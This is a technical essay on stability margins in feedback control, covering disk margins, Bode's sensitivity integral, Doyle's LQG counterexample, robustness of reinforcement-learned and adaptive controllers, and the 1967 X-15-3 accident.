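For u = −2x, the table lists no upper limit on gain and a delay margin of 0.60 seconds. But the loop becomes unstable if the motor is 50 per cent stronger than modeled and there is also a delay of 0.5 seconds. The stronger motor raises the crossover frequency to 2.83 radians per second, which reduces the delay margin to 0.44 seconds. Each error is within its own margin, but each margin was calculated assuming the rest of the model was exact.

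*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) constructs an extreme case, a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain limits of 0.2 and 2.1. The curve traced by L(jω) passes close to −1 between the points that define the two margins, so a small change in gain together with a small change in phase is enough to make it reach −1. An engineer who looked only at the margins would probably still approve the loop.

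They explain that this was seldom a problem when engineers designed controllers with graphs, because those controllers were simple and had too few adjustable parameters to combine good gain and phase margins with poor tolerance to simultaneous gain and phase errors. An automated search over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making that tolerance worse. Training a neural network is such a search, with hundreds of parameters or more.

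An obvious remedy is to measure the shortest distance from L(jω) to −1, which is s_m = 1/(peak of |S|). Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives what this distance guarantees:

- the gain may rise at least to 1/(1 − s_m) and fall at least to 1/(1 + s_m);
- the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(s_m/2).

No such bounds exist in the other direction, since good gain and phase margins are compatible with an arbitrarily small s_m.

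The loop with k = 2 meets these bounds exactly. Its |1 + L| = |(jω + 1)/(jω − 1)| = 1 at every frequency, so L traces a circle of radius 1 around the critical point. The formulas give gain limits of 0.5 and infinity and a phase margin of 60 degrees, as in the table. The MIT lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) list these margins as guaranteed for every linear quadratic regulator with ordinary positive weights, but the guarantee no longer holds when the controller has to estimate part of the state.

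### The disk margin

Let the real loop be fL, where f is a complex number that would be 1 if the model were exact. The size of f is the gain error and its angle is the phase error, so one number covers both. Seiler and colleagues define a set of such errors, D(α, σ), as all the values of

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ),

where δ is any complex number smaller than α in size. For moderate α these values fill a disk around 1. The skew σ determines whether the gain can rise by a larger factor than it can fall (σ above 0) or the reverse (σ below 0). With σ = 0 the formula is f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ) and the two factors are equal. For α = 2/3, for example, the gain runs from a half to 2.

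The disk margin α_max is the largest α such that the loop is stable for every f in the disk.

1. A pole is on the imaginary axis when 1 + fL(jω) = 0.
2. The left side equals (1 + L) + (f − 1)L. Dividing by 1 + L gives 1 + (f − 1)T = 0.
3. The definition of f gives f − 1 = δ/(1 − ½(1 + σ)δ). After substituting this and T = 1 − S, the condition is (S + ½(σ − 1))δ = 1.
4. Let M be the peak of |S + ½(σ − 1)| over all frequencies. If |δ| is below 1/M, the left side is smaller than 1 in size at every frequency and cannot equal 1. The poles start on the stable side, move continuously as δ grows from zero, and can never cross.
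5. At the peak frequency, the number δ = 1/(S + ½(σ − 1)) has size exactly 1/M and satisfies the condition, so any larger disk contains an error that destabilises the loop.

Hence

α_max = 1 / (peak of |S + (σ − 1)/2|).

Step 4 is an instance of the small-gain theorem. If two stable systems form a feedback loop and the product of their largest amplifications is below 1, the loop is stable, because a signal shrinks on every trip around it and dies out. The argument uses only the size of δ, so the error may be a stable system with its own hidden state variables. A Lyapunov function of the nominal state alone could not handle such an error.

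The disk margin equals 1/(peak of |S|), which is the distance s_m, when σ = 1, and 1/(peak of |T|) when σ = −1. Engineers also call s_m the vector margin or modulus margin, and *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026) treats both terms as other names for the disk margin.

Seiler and colleagues work through the loop

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

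If only the gain changes, it can rise by a factor of 3.6 or fall to zero without destabilizing the loop. The phase margin is 29.1 degrees. For σ = 0, |S − ½| peaks at 2.18, at 1.94 radians per second, so the disk margin is 1/2.18, or 0.46. This guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 and for phase changes up to 25.8 degrees. These ranges are narrower than the classical ones because the guarantee also covers every combination of gain and phase changes inside the disk.

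Step 5 also gives the worst error, f = 1.128 − 0.483j. This is 23 per cent too much gain with 23 degrees of lag, which a slightly strong motor and a delay of 0.21 seconds would produce. The error can't be identified from the classical figures, which put the gain limit at 260 per cent too much. A small filter, about (0.63s + 3.2)/(s + 2.0), has the same effect at the critical frequency and stays within the disk at all other frequencies. Engineers can insert this filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what the failure would look like.

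A disk margin also measures how close a loop already is to instability. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) raised the feedback gains of a simulated mass on a spring in steps and found that the disk margin shrank to zero at a gain of 3, where any further error could cause instability. It also notes that the disk margin's main restriction is its reliance on a linear model. Most learned controllers are nonlinear, so computing their margins requires additional tools.

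### Model error that grows with frequency

A single disk treats a slow drift and a fast vibration alike, although most models are much better at predicting slow motion. The derivation above allows for this, because step 4 compares sizes separately at each frequency. Take σ = −1, so that f = 1 + δ and δ is simply the relative error of the model. If r(ω) is the largest relative error at frequency ω, and the error does not itself introduce an instability, the loop is stable whenever

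|T(jω)| · r(ω) < 1 at every frequency.

MIT derives the condition for a constant r from the requirement that 1 + (1 + δ)L never equal zero.

For the two example policies, |T| = k/√((k − 1)² + ω²). At very low frequencies, u = −2x therefore tolerates a relative error of 50 per cent and u = −10x tolerates 90 per cent. The tolerances are equal at 1.5 radians per second, and above that frequency u = −2x tolerates more. At 10 radians per second it tolerates about 500 per cent, compared with about 135 per cent for u = −10x. Relative errors above 100 per cent are common at high frequencies. A pure delay τ, for instance, has a relative error of 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which reaches 200 per cent when the delay is half a cycle.

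For u = −10x, this test passes delays up to about 0.14 seconds, slightly less than the exact margin of 0.148 seconds. The test is stricter because it allows for every error as large as the delay's, with any phase, and some of those errors are worse than a delay.

Design models are usually less accurate at high frequencies, as measurements on hard disk drives show. Seiler and colleagues plot the responses of many drives, supplied by Seagate, against the simple model used for design. The model matches the drives up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a normalised frequency scale. Above that, the drives differ from the model and from one another in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees may be enough for a controller that acts only below that frequency, but a faster controller needs a larger margin because its crossover lies where the model is poor.

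One can also plot the disk margin, 1/|S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|, against frequency and compare it with the expected error. This shows weaknesses away from the crossover. In another loop that Seiler and colleagues analyse, the plant resonates near 10 radians per second. |L| rises again to about 0.4 there, so there is no second crossover and the phase margin does not reflect the resonance, but the plotted margin dips. If the real structure had less than about 40 per cent of the modeled damping, the resonant peak in |L| would exceed 1.

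### Several inputs and outputs

A quadrotor has four motors, and an error in one of them need not match an error in another. The simplest practice is to insert an error in one channel at a time while all the others stay exact. Seiler and colleagues show how badly that can mislead with a simplified model of a spinning satellite, which has two inputs and two outputs. If the gains of the two inputs are f₁ and f₂ times their modeled values, the closed-loop poles solve

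s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 0.

If one input is 10 per cent weaker than modelled and the other is 10 per cent stronger, the constant term becomes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. The design would still look exceptionally robust if each channel were tested separately. When f₂ = 1, the last term vanishes, so the loop is stable for every positive f₁, and the phase margin in each channel is 90 degrees.

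Changing all channels equally does not reveal the problem either. When f₁ = f₂, the last term is never negative, and the loop is again stable for every positive gain. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) warns of this limitation in power systems, where the generalized Nyquist test, a standard stability test for several connected loops, checks only equal changes in every channel.

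The multi-loop disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable whenever every channel's δ is smaller than α, even if the δs differ. For the satellite's two inputs it is 0.0997, which corresponds to gain changes of roughly 10 per cent. With errors at the two outputs as well, it falls to 0.0498, or about 5 per cent. Most systems tolerate larger errors. In an aircraft pitch controller from the same tutorial, the gain can range from 0.44 to 2.26 when the error is only at the plant's input. Independent errors in the modeled lift force and pitching moment narrow the range to 0.65–1.54.

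This margin is harder to compute than a peak of |S|. It is the reciprocal of the peak of the structured singular value, μ, which measures how small a set of independent errors can be and still destabilise the loop. μ is difficult to compute exactly, so software calculates upper and lower bounds on it. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) obtained a multi-loop margin of 3.01 decibels and 19.52 degrees for its nominal quadrotor. For the worst case over uncertain parameters, the two bounds did not meet, so the paper could give only a range, and a safety argument can use only the pessimistic end of it.

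### What no controller can avoid

If margins are valuable, one might hope to train for them and obtain as much as one likes. For an unstable plant, a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered for electronic amplifiers, and that later authors extended, restricts what is possible. In the form that Grauer uses, it reads

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L),

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero upwards. It holds when L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does with real motors and sensors.

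Feedback is useful where |S| is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. For a stable plant and controller, the right side is zero, so every improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable plant, the right side is positive, so the total deterioration must exceed the total improvement. Stein (1989) brought the law to wide attention in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

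Bode's integral law does not apply to the loop k/(s − 1), because its gain falls off only as 1/ω. That is how |S| could equal 1 at every frequency for k = 2. With a motor lag of 0.1 seconds added, the law applies. The integral of ln |S| over positive frequencies then equals π, and |S| is above 1 at every positive frequency, with a peak of 1.22.

On paper there is a way out, since the dirt could lie in an arbitrarily thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein's reply is that a thin layer requires L to follow a precise curve over that whole range, and no physical machine is predictable enough. Above some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, engineers can be sure only that the response dies away. All the dirt must therefore lie below Ω. If |S| is constant up to Ω and 1 beyond it, a plant with one unstable pole p has

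peak of |S| = e^(πp/Ω).

This explains why short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top has p = √(g/ℓ), where g is now the acceleration of gravity, and Stein puts the bandwidth of a human hand at 10 to 15 radians per second. The formula then gives a peak between 2.5 and 4 for a half-metre stick and between 8 and 22 for a 10-centimetre stick. Even a peak of 8 means that the loop passes within a distance of 1/8 of the critical point.

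Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole at 6 rad/s. With an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s and good performance required up to 3 rad/s, the smallest possible sensitivity peak is about 1.75, and the best phase margin Stein could construct was 35 degrees. The military specification required 45 degrees, so the aircraft flew with an exemption. Several design teams had tried to meet the requirement with modern design software and argued for a long time about what they were doing wrong.

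Grauer checked this estimate against six detailed linear models of the X-29. The two most unstable have phase margins of about 35 degrees, as Stein calculated, but their sensitivity peaks of 2.0 and 2.7 are worse than he calculated. Stein's bandwidth figure of 40 radians per second was correct, but he attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate, whereas Grauer traces it to the actuators and a part of the control law that compensates for their lag. The available bandwidth is therefore partly the designer's choice, not fixed by the hardware as Stein described. For a newer aircraft, the X-59, a bandwidth guessed from the hardware gave overly optimistic results. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

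Havre and Skogestad also qualify the law in *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants*. They find that instability mainly forces a controller to use its inputs actively, and that instability limits control of the output only if the plant also has a zero in the right half of the complex plane. A plant with such a zero first responds in the wrong direction, or has an unstable motion that the output does not show. Their result is compatible with Stein's because finite bandwidth prevents a real controller from acting as quickly as their analysis allows.

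Stein writes that the trade-off applies to every controller, "no matter how it was designed", but the proof is for linear loops. For a neural network that is smooth near the target, it applies to the linear approximation of the closed loop there, and so to the stability margins for small motions. Training can shift sensitivity from some frequencies to others, but it can't reduce the total, measured as the integral of log sensitivity over frequency.

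Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether a related limit shows up in training. In their simulation, a controller balances a one-metre pole on a cart while seeing only one point on the pole. If that point is below the top, the plant acquires a zero of the kind that Havre and Skogestad describe, and lowering the point moves the zero closer to the plant's unstable pole. Every linear controller then has a peak of |T| above a known bound, and similar bounds exist for nonlinear controllers. For points at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 metres, the formula gives lower bounds of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.9. By the condition on |T|, a loop with a peak of 3.9 fails for some relative model error of 26 per cent, whether its controller was learned or designed by hand.

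They trained policies by reinforcement learning and counted for how many of 500 time steps the pole stayed up. The policies received either the exact position of the point or an estimate from colour images that was off by 0.25 per cent of the range.

| Height of the visible point | Exact position | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 500 | 420 |
| 0.9 m | 500 | 252 |
| 0.8 m | 500 | 125 |
| 0.7 m | 89 | 81 |

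A small sensor error does more damage as the point is lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 metres, as the bound on |T| predicts. Controllers that Xu and colleagues designed by robust-control methods from a fitted model also deteriorated. Noise amplification cannot explain the collapse at 0.7 metres with exact measurements. Xu and colleagues suggest that training yields almost no useful reward when only near-perfect policies keep the pole up.

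## Can a near-optimal or provably stable controller fail under a tiny model error?

A controller can be optimal for its model, or come with a stability proof, and still have margins close to zero. The control engineer John Doyle published the classic counterexample in 1978. It is easiest to understand when compared with a design for the same plant that measures every state variable.

### Optimal control with every state variable measured

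A linear quadratic regulator minimises a weighted total of squared state errors and squared commands. With the whole state measured, it has the guaranteed margins given earlier: at least 60 degrees of phase, and any gain above half the modeled value. Doyle's plant has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u

The model takes m, the strength of the motor, to be 1. If the cost is the integral of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the optimal policy is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f is the number 2 + √(4 + q). The closed-loop poles solve s² + (fm − 2)s + 1 = 0, so the loop is stable for every m above 2/f. A larger q makes the controller more aggressive:

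| Weight q | Gain may fall to | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 62 degrees | 0.27 s |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 87 degrees | 0.045 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 90 degrees | 0.0016 s |

With the largest weight, the regulator would still work if the motor had only 0.2% of its modeled strength, but a delay of 1.6 milliseconds destabilizes it. This happens because the crossover frequency is high, as with u = −10x earlier, and the gain and phase guarantee does not limit that frequency.

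A neglected lag has a similar effect. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a servo motor, whose electrical time constant τ designers usually leave out. The model is 1/(s(1 + s)), the real motor is 1/(s(1 + s)(1 + τs)), and the cost is the squared angle plus Q times the squared command. For a continuous-time regulator, one can calculate by hand that the largest tolerable τ is 0.85 times the motor's main time constant for Q = 0.01 and 0.047 times for Q = 0.000001. With a very small penalty on control effort, the loop therefore depends on the motor responding almost instantly.

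These failures come from demanding extreme speed, and a moderate choice of weights avoids them. In Doyle's counterexample no choice of weights does.

### Doyle's counterexample

Now suppose the controller measures only x₁, with some sensor noise, and one random disturbance pushes both state variables equally. The textbook solution is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects the copy in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted x₁. The controller then applies the regulator's formula to these estimates. No other controller with the same measurements has a lower expected cost.

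If the sensor noise has variance 1 and the disturbance has variance σ, the filter multiplies the difference by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for both state variables. The closed loop has four poles, two from the plant and two from the filter, and they solve

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df = 0.

The poles can all have negative real parts only if every coefficient is positive, and the constant term is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, both d and f are 4.24, so the limit is 1.056, and a motor 5.6 per cent stronger than modeled destabilises the loop. The complete stability test also gives a lower limit of 0.92. The regulator with both states measured had no upper limit and a lower limit of 0.47.

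Since d and f are always above 4, the upper limit stays below 1.0625, and it approaches 1 as the weights grow. For q = σ = 1,000, a motor 0.09 per cent too strong destabilises the system. Reducing the penalty on control effort or assuming a larger disturbance makes the design more sensitive to error on this plant, although engineers had often made these changes hoping to reduce that sensitivity.

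The cause is the filter, which predicts the effect of every command assuming m = 1. When the motor is stronger, x₂ changes more than predicted and x₁ follows. The filter treats the discrepancy as a disturbance that pushed both variables equally, so it corrects both estimates by the same amount, although the extra force acted only on x₂.

The same weakness shows in the frequency response. In the equation for the poles, the terms that contain m − 1 add up to (m − 1)df(2s − 1), so the loop transfer function L has a zero at s = 1/2 whatever the weights. The plant has two unstable poles at s = 1. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) therefore equals 1 at s = 1/2 and has a double zero at s = 1, so its peak is at least ((1 + 1/2)/(1 − 1/2))² = 9. This means L passes within 1/9 of the critical point −1. Xu and colleagues' pole-balancing task had a similar bound because the camera saw a low point on the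 pole, whereas here the zero comes from the optimal controller.

The gain range is still narrow under an arguably less contrived disturbance, one that acts only on x₂, where the motor also acts, instead of pushing both variables identically. For q = σ = 1 it runs from 0.91 to 1.08. In this case, however, assuming a larger disturbance widens the range. At σ = 1,000,000 it is 0.52 to 6.05, close to that of the regulator with full measurements. Engineers do this deliberately and call it loop transfer recovery. They design the filter for a disturbance that nobody expects, so it is no longer optimal for the expected one.

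### Policy search on Doyle's plant

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) showed in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that model-free reinforcement learning can still have the weakness that comes from trusting a model's equations. An LQG problem is also a reinforcement learning problem with partial observations, in which the reward is the negative of the cost. A successful search therefore approaches the LQG controller and its stability margins.

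They sampled Doyle's plant every 0.1 seconds and set q and the disturbance variance to 1,000. The policy was a linear system with two internal states and four free parameters, none tied to the plant's equations. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. The best policy's objective value was 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum.

| | Optimal LQG controller | Best policy found |
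|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain may fall to | 0.9802 | 0.9633 |
| Gain may rise to | 1.0007 | 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.07 degrees | 0.33 degrees |

The learned policy becomes unstable if the motor is 1.1 per cent stronger than modelled. The policy's stability margins are poor but still better than those of the optimal controller, so more training would eventually make them worse by bringing the policy closer to the optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler note that the difference between two robots of the same type could make the policy fail.

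Doyle's plant is unstable, but stable plants can have the same problem. One example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped flexing motion at 10. The optimal controller tolerates a gain error of only 0.9 per cent. A policy search was limited to controllers with three internal states, too few to include the optimal controller, which has four. In 25 repetitions, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. Their disk margins, given as the largest factor by which the gain may rise, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31.

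Policies from the same training procedure, with nearly the same cost, differed more than twentyfold in the gain error they tolerated. That range matters more than the poor values at its lower end, because an engineer who compared only the policies' costs could not tell which ones tolerated more error.

Training with more process noise can make a controller less robust to model error. Venkataraman and Seiler note that margins on Doyle's plant shrink as the variance of the process noise grows, which the formula for d already implies. Process noise does not depend on the controller's commands, but an error in the motor's strength acts through them, like the delay in the obstacle example. A policy can learn to reject the noise by reacting harder, and a wrong gain then does more harm.

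They therefore randomised the gain during training by giving the plant (1 + δ)u instead of u, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They tried b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 training runs per level on Doyle's plant and 25 on the aircraft. On both plants, the disk margin and the cost rose with b, so the designer can adjust b to trade performance for robustness directly. Reducing the reward for small state errors also helps on Doyle's plant, but its effect is harder to predict in more complex problems.

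The experiment's policies are linear and have only four or six parameters. The search used exact costs and gradients from matrix equations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would estimate them from noisy runs. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce such margins, but it does not measure how often deep networks have them on ordinary tasks. The repair is also empirical, so training at b = 0.4 does not prove that the loop tolerates a gain error of 40 per cent.

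### Does randomising the plant give a guarantee?

For a plant with one state variable, random variation in the design does give a provable tolerance. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, consider the closed loop

x(next) = (a + δ)x,

where δ is a fresh random number at each step, with mean 0 and variance α. The average of x² is multiplied by a² + α at each step, so it dies away exactly when a² + α is below 1. Now replace the random δ with a constant error φ. If |φ| is at most √(a² + α) − |a|, then |a + φ| is at most √(a² + α), which is below 1, and the loop with the constant error is stable.

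If the designer requires stability with α = 0.36, |a| must be below 0.8, and the loop tolerates every constant error up to 0.2. With α = 0, |a| can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the loop may tolerate almost no error. Gravell and colleagues also prove that policy gradient methods find the optimal controller for linear plants with such noise. They note that the relationship between noise variance and tolerated error is considerably more complex with several states and inputs.

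Domain randomisation, a broader version of this idea used in robotics, trains one policy on many simulated plants with different parameters. It minimises the average cost, so the resulting policy can still fail on some of the plants. One example is the plant dx/dt = x + b u with u = −kx, a cost of x² + u² and two-second training runs, where b is 1 in 99 per cent of the simulated plants and 0.3 in the rest. The average cost is lowest at k of about 2.4, but the plants with b = 0.3 need k above 3.3 to be stable. The policy with the lowest average cost leaves them unstable because they are only 1 per cent of the plants and the instability adds little to the cost in two seconds.

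A plant that the policy fails to stabilise has infinite cost over an infinite horizon, so a finite average cost means that the policy stabilises every sampled plant. Recent theory for linear plants builds on this. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost while keeping the closed loops stable at every iteration. It leaves nonlinear plants and guarantees from finite data to future work. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves that policy gradient methods converge for linear policies that use a finite window of past measurements. Convergence here means that training reaches a low average cost, which does not by itself guarantee anything about plants outside the sample.

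*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares randomisation, which designs for average performance across plants, with robust control, which designs for the worst plant in a set. With plenty of data and a well-chosen distribution of parameters, randomisation approaches the optimal cost as fast as any method can. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise the plant even when the parameter estimates are coarse, although it may be overly cautious.

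The choice of which parameters to randomise in training matters as much as their ranges. If every simulated motor responds instantly, a policy can work on all of them and still fail on a real motor with a lag. Similarly, scaling both input gains of the spinning satellite described earlier by the same random factor would not reveal its weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler recommend perturbing each channel independently when a plant has several inputs.

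Work on deep policies has begun to refer to stability margins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists gain and delay margins among its criteria for evaluating controllers, but it defines them through the frequency response of a linear loop, which a deep network does not have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty explicitly and uses the ν-gap, a distance between linear plants that ranges from 0 to 1. If a linear controller's robustness figure for one plant exceeds the gap to another, the controller stabilises both. For the paper's stable plant, the gap to a delay-free benchmark grows from 0.11 at a delay of 5 seconds to 0.89 at 150 seconds.

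The theorem needs a verified margin for the particular linear controller in the loop, so the paper does not treat the benchmark's robustness figure of 0.79 as a certified margin for the deep policy. The figure therefore does not establish that the policy tolerates a delay of 50 seconds, even though the gap at that delay is smaller, at 0.63.

### Adaptive controllers with stability proofs

Adaptive controllers are meant to correct model errors, not merely tolerate them, and by 1980 several groups had proved such controllers stable. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982; revised version published in 1985) gives a counterexample showing that those proofs did not account for unmodeled dynamics.

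The designer believes that the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u. The policy is u = k_y y + k_r r, where r is the commanded value. A reference model with its pole at −3 produces the desired output y_m, and the controller adjusts both gains according to the error e = y − y_m:

dk_y/dt = −e y, dk_r/dt = −e r.

Let a star mark the unknown gains that would make the loop match the reference model. Then

V = e²/2 + (k_y − k_y*)² + (k_r − k_r*)²

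dV/dt = −3e².

V never rises, so the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error e goes to zero. The proof is correct, and the controller needs no knowledge of the ideal gains. But dV/dt depends only on e, so nothing drives the gains towards their ideal values once e is zero.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that also had the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a pair of well-damped poles about fifteen times faster than the modeled one. With constant gains, this plant is stable for every k_y between −17.0 and 0.5. Judged by gain margin alone, the loop was very robust at the simulations' starting value of k_y = −0.65, because the feedback gain could grow 26-fold before the fast poles made the loop unstable.

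They then added a small sine wave to the measured output. This disturbance appears in both y and e, so the product −e y contains the negative of its square, which pushes k_y downwards on average. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation while k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. Another simulation used less damped fast poles, with the factor 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t. The disturbance was a fifth of the earlier size, but instability took about as long because k_y had to drift only to −4.4. Even a constant sensor offset of 3, with a command of zero, eventually destabilised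 the original plant.

The command can cause a faster failure. At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant's response lags by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the adaptation changes the gains in the wrong direction and reinforces the error. With the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the system became unstable within a 20-second simulation, while the gains were still well within the range that is safe when they are held constant. The system did not become unstable with the command 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, where the lag is 133 degrees.

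Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that, without changes, these algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other control methods. But in the 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where engineers can guarantee stability in another way, for example by switching to a known backup controller.

### How the field replied

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper of Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström attributed the problem to the data. A constant command is enough to determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. The pairs of gains that give the correct steady output form a line, and any disturbance can move the controller along it. A slow sine wave in the command determines both gains, which satisfies the condition called persistent excitation. Åström suggested that if the command is not informative enough, the controller can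 add a test signal or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this. Excitation can make the ideal adaptive loop exponentially stable, which gives it some tolerance for model error, but that tolerance may be extremely small. The excitation signal must also be mostly at low frequencies, because the sine wave at 16.1 radians per second meets the usual definition of exciting but still destabilises the loop. The signal must also be strong enough to outweigh the disturbance, so the machine has to keep moving just to keep its controller stable.

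Other remedies change the adaptation law. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. This prevents the drift if the threshold exceeds every error that disturbances and hidden dynamics can cause, so the designer must know a bound on those errors. Leakage adds a term that pulls each gain back towards a fixed value, for instance dk_y/dt = −e y − λk_y with a small positive λ. It needs no threshold, but it pulls the gains away from their correct values even when there is no disturbance, so the tracking error no longer goes to zero.

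Projection confines the gains to a chosen range. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* proves that a version of it gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. In the Rohrs example, the range for k_y would have to exclude −17.0, and choosing it requires some idea of how fast the hidden poles are. The foundations of robust adaptive control date from the early 1980s, but practically meaningful stability margins remained an open problem, according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, which proposes a solution.

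A recent learned controller by Cirrincione and Fagiolini relies on a similar bound. It combines a classical adaptive controller for robot arms with a learned policy, a learned Lyapunov function and a learned model of the unknown dynamics. Their proof of exponential stability requires a bound on the learned model's largest error anywhere in the operating region. Training estimates the average squared error, which can be small even when the largest error is not, so they calibrate the bound empirically. They also warn that strong disturbances may carry the arm out of this region.

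### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

An adaptive controller was in use during a fatal accident long before the Rohrs example. The X-15-3, one of three American X-15 research rocket planes, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the plane entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound and later broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

The MH-96 had no stability proof. It raised its gains until it detected oscillation in its own output at frequencies where instability was likely, and then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as possible as air density and speed changed enormously during a flight. By design, the loop therefore had very little gain margin. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), which covers 65 flights, reports benefits but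 also occasions when the gains exceeded the stable limit and caused divergent motions.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident. They had no flight recordings of the crash and relied on the radio transcript for the order of events. They represented an electrical disturbance, which had occurred at about 26 kilometres during the climb, as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the peak altitude and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gains then entered a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation of constant size, and the controller could not bring the nose up.

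The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings that preceded the drift, or the pilot's recovery from the spin. The 80 per cent figure is an assumption that produces a similar sequence of events, and other faults might produce one too.

The same study replaces the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a Lyapunov proof and completes the manoeuvre despite the fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all the X-15 flights would have ended safely with this controller, which goes well beyond the evidence. The simulated fault is a loss of control effectiveness, and the controller's equations already include an unknown loss of this kind, along with a known actuator limit. The test therefore stays within the assumptions of the proof. In 2008 they called the design "provably correct". The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek,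 Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), instead names it for its gain scheduling and its allowance for actuator limits.

A NASA timeline suggests that adaptation can explain only part of the accident. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) puts the start of the spin at 10:34:01, the pilot's recovery from it at 10:34:30, the start of the MH-96's limit cycle at 10:34:37, and the breakup of the aircraft at 10:34:54. According to these times, the limit cycle did not cause the spin, but it was under way during the last 17 seconds before the breakup, when the pilot still needed to pull out of the dive. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also misled the pilot, and to oversights in the design of the cockpit displays and controls.

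## How is a stability margin computed for a neural network?

Gain, phase, delay and disk margins describe linear loops, whose frequency response does not depend on the amplitude of the input sine wave. A neural network, however, distorts a sine wave by an amount that varies with its amplitude.

A network with one neuron is enough to show the difficulty. Let the plant again be dx/dt = x + b u, with b = 1 in the model, and let the policy be

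u = −3 tanh x.

The function tanh x is close to x near zero and levels off at 1. This policy makes a sine wave of height 0.1 about three times as tall, but turns one of height 10 into an almost square wave of height 3. Its gain is therefore 3 for small motions and far lower for large ones, and the plant needs a gain above 1. From a starting value x₀, the state returns to zero only if b is above x₀/(3 tanh x₀):

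| Starting value x₀ | b must be above |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 |

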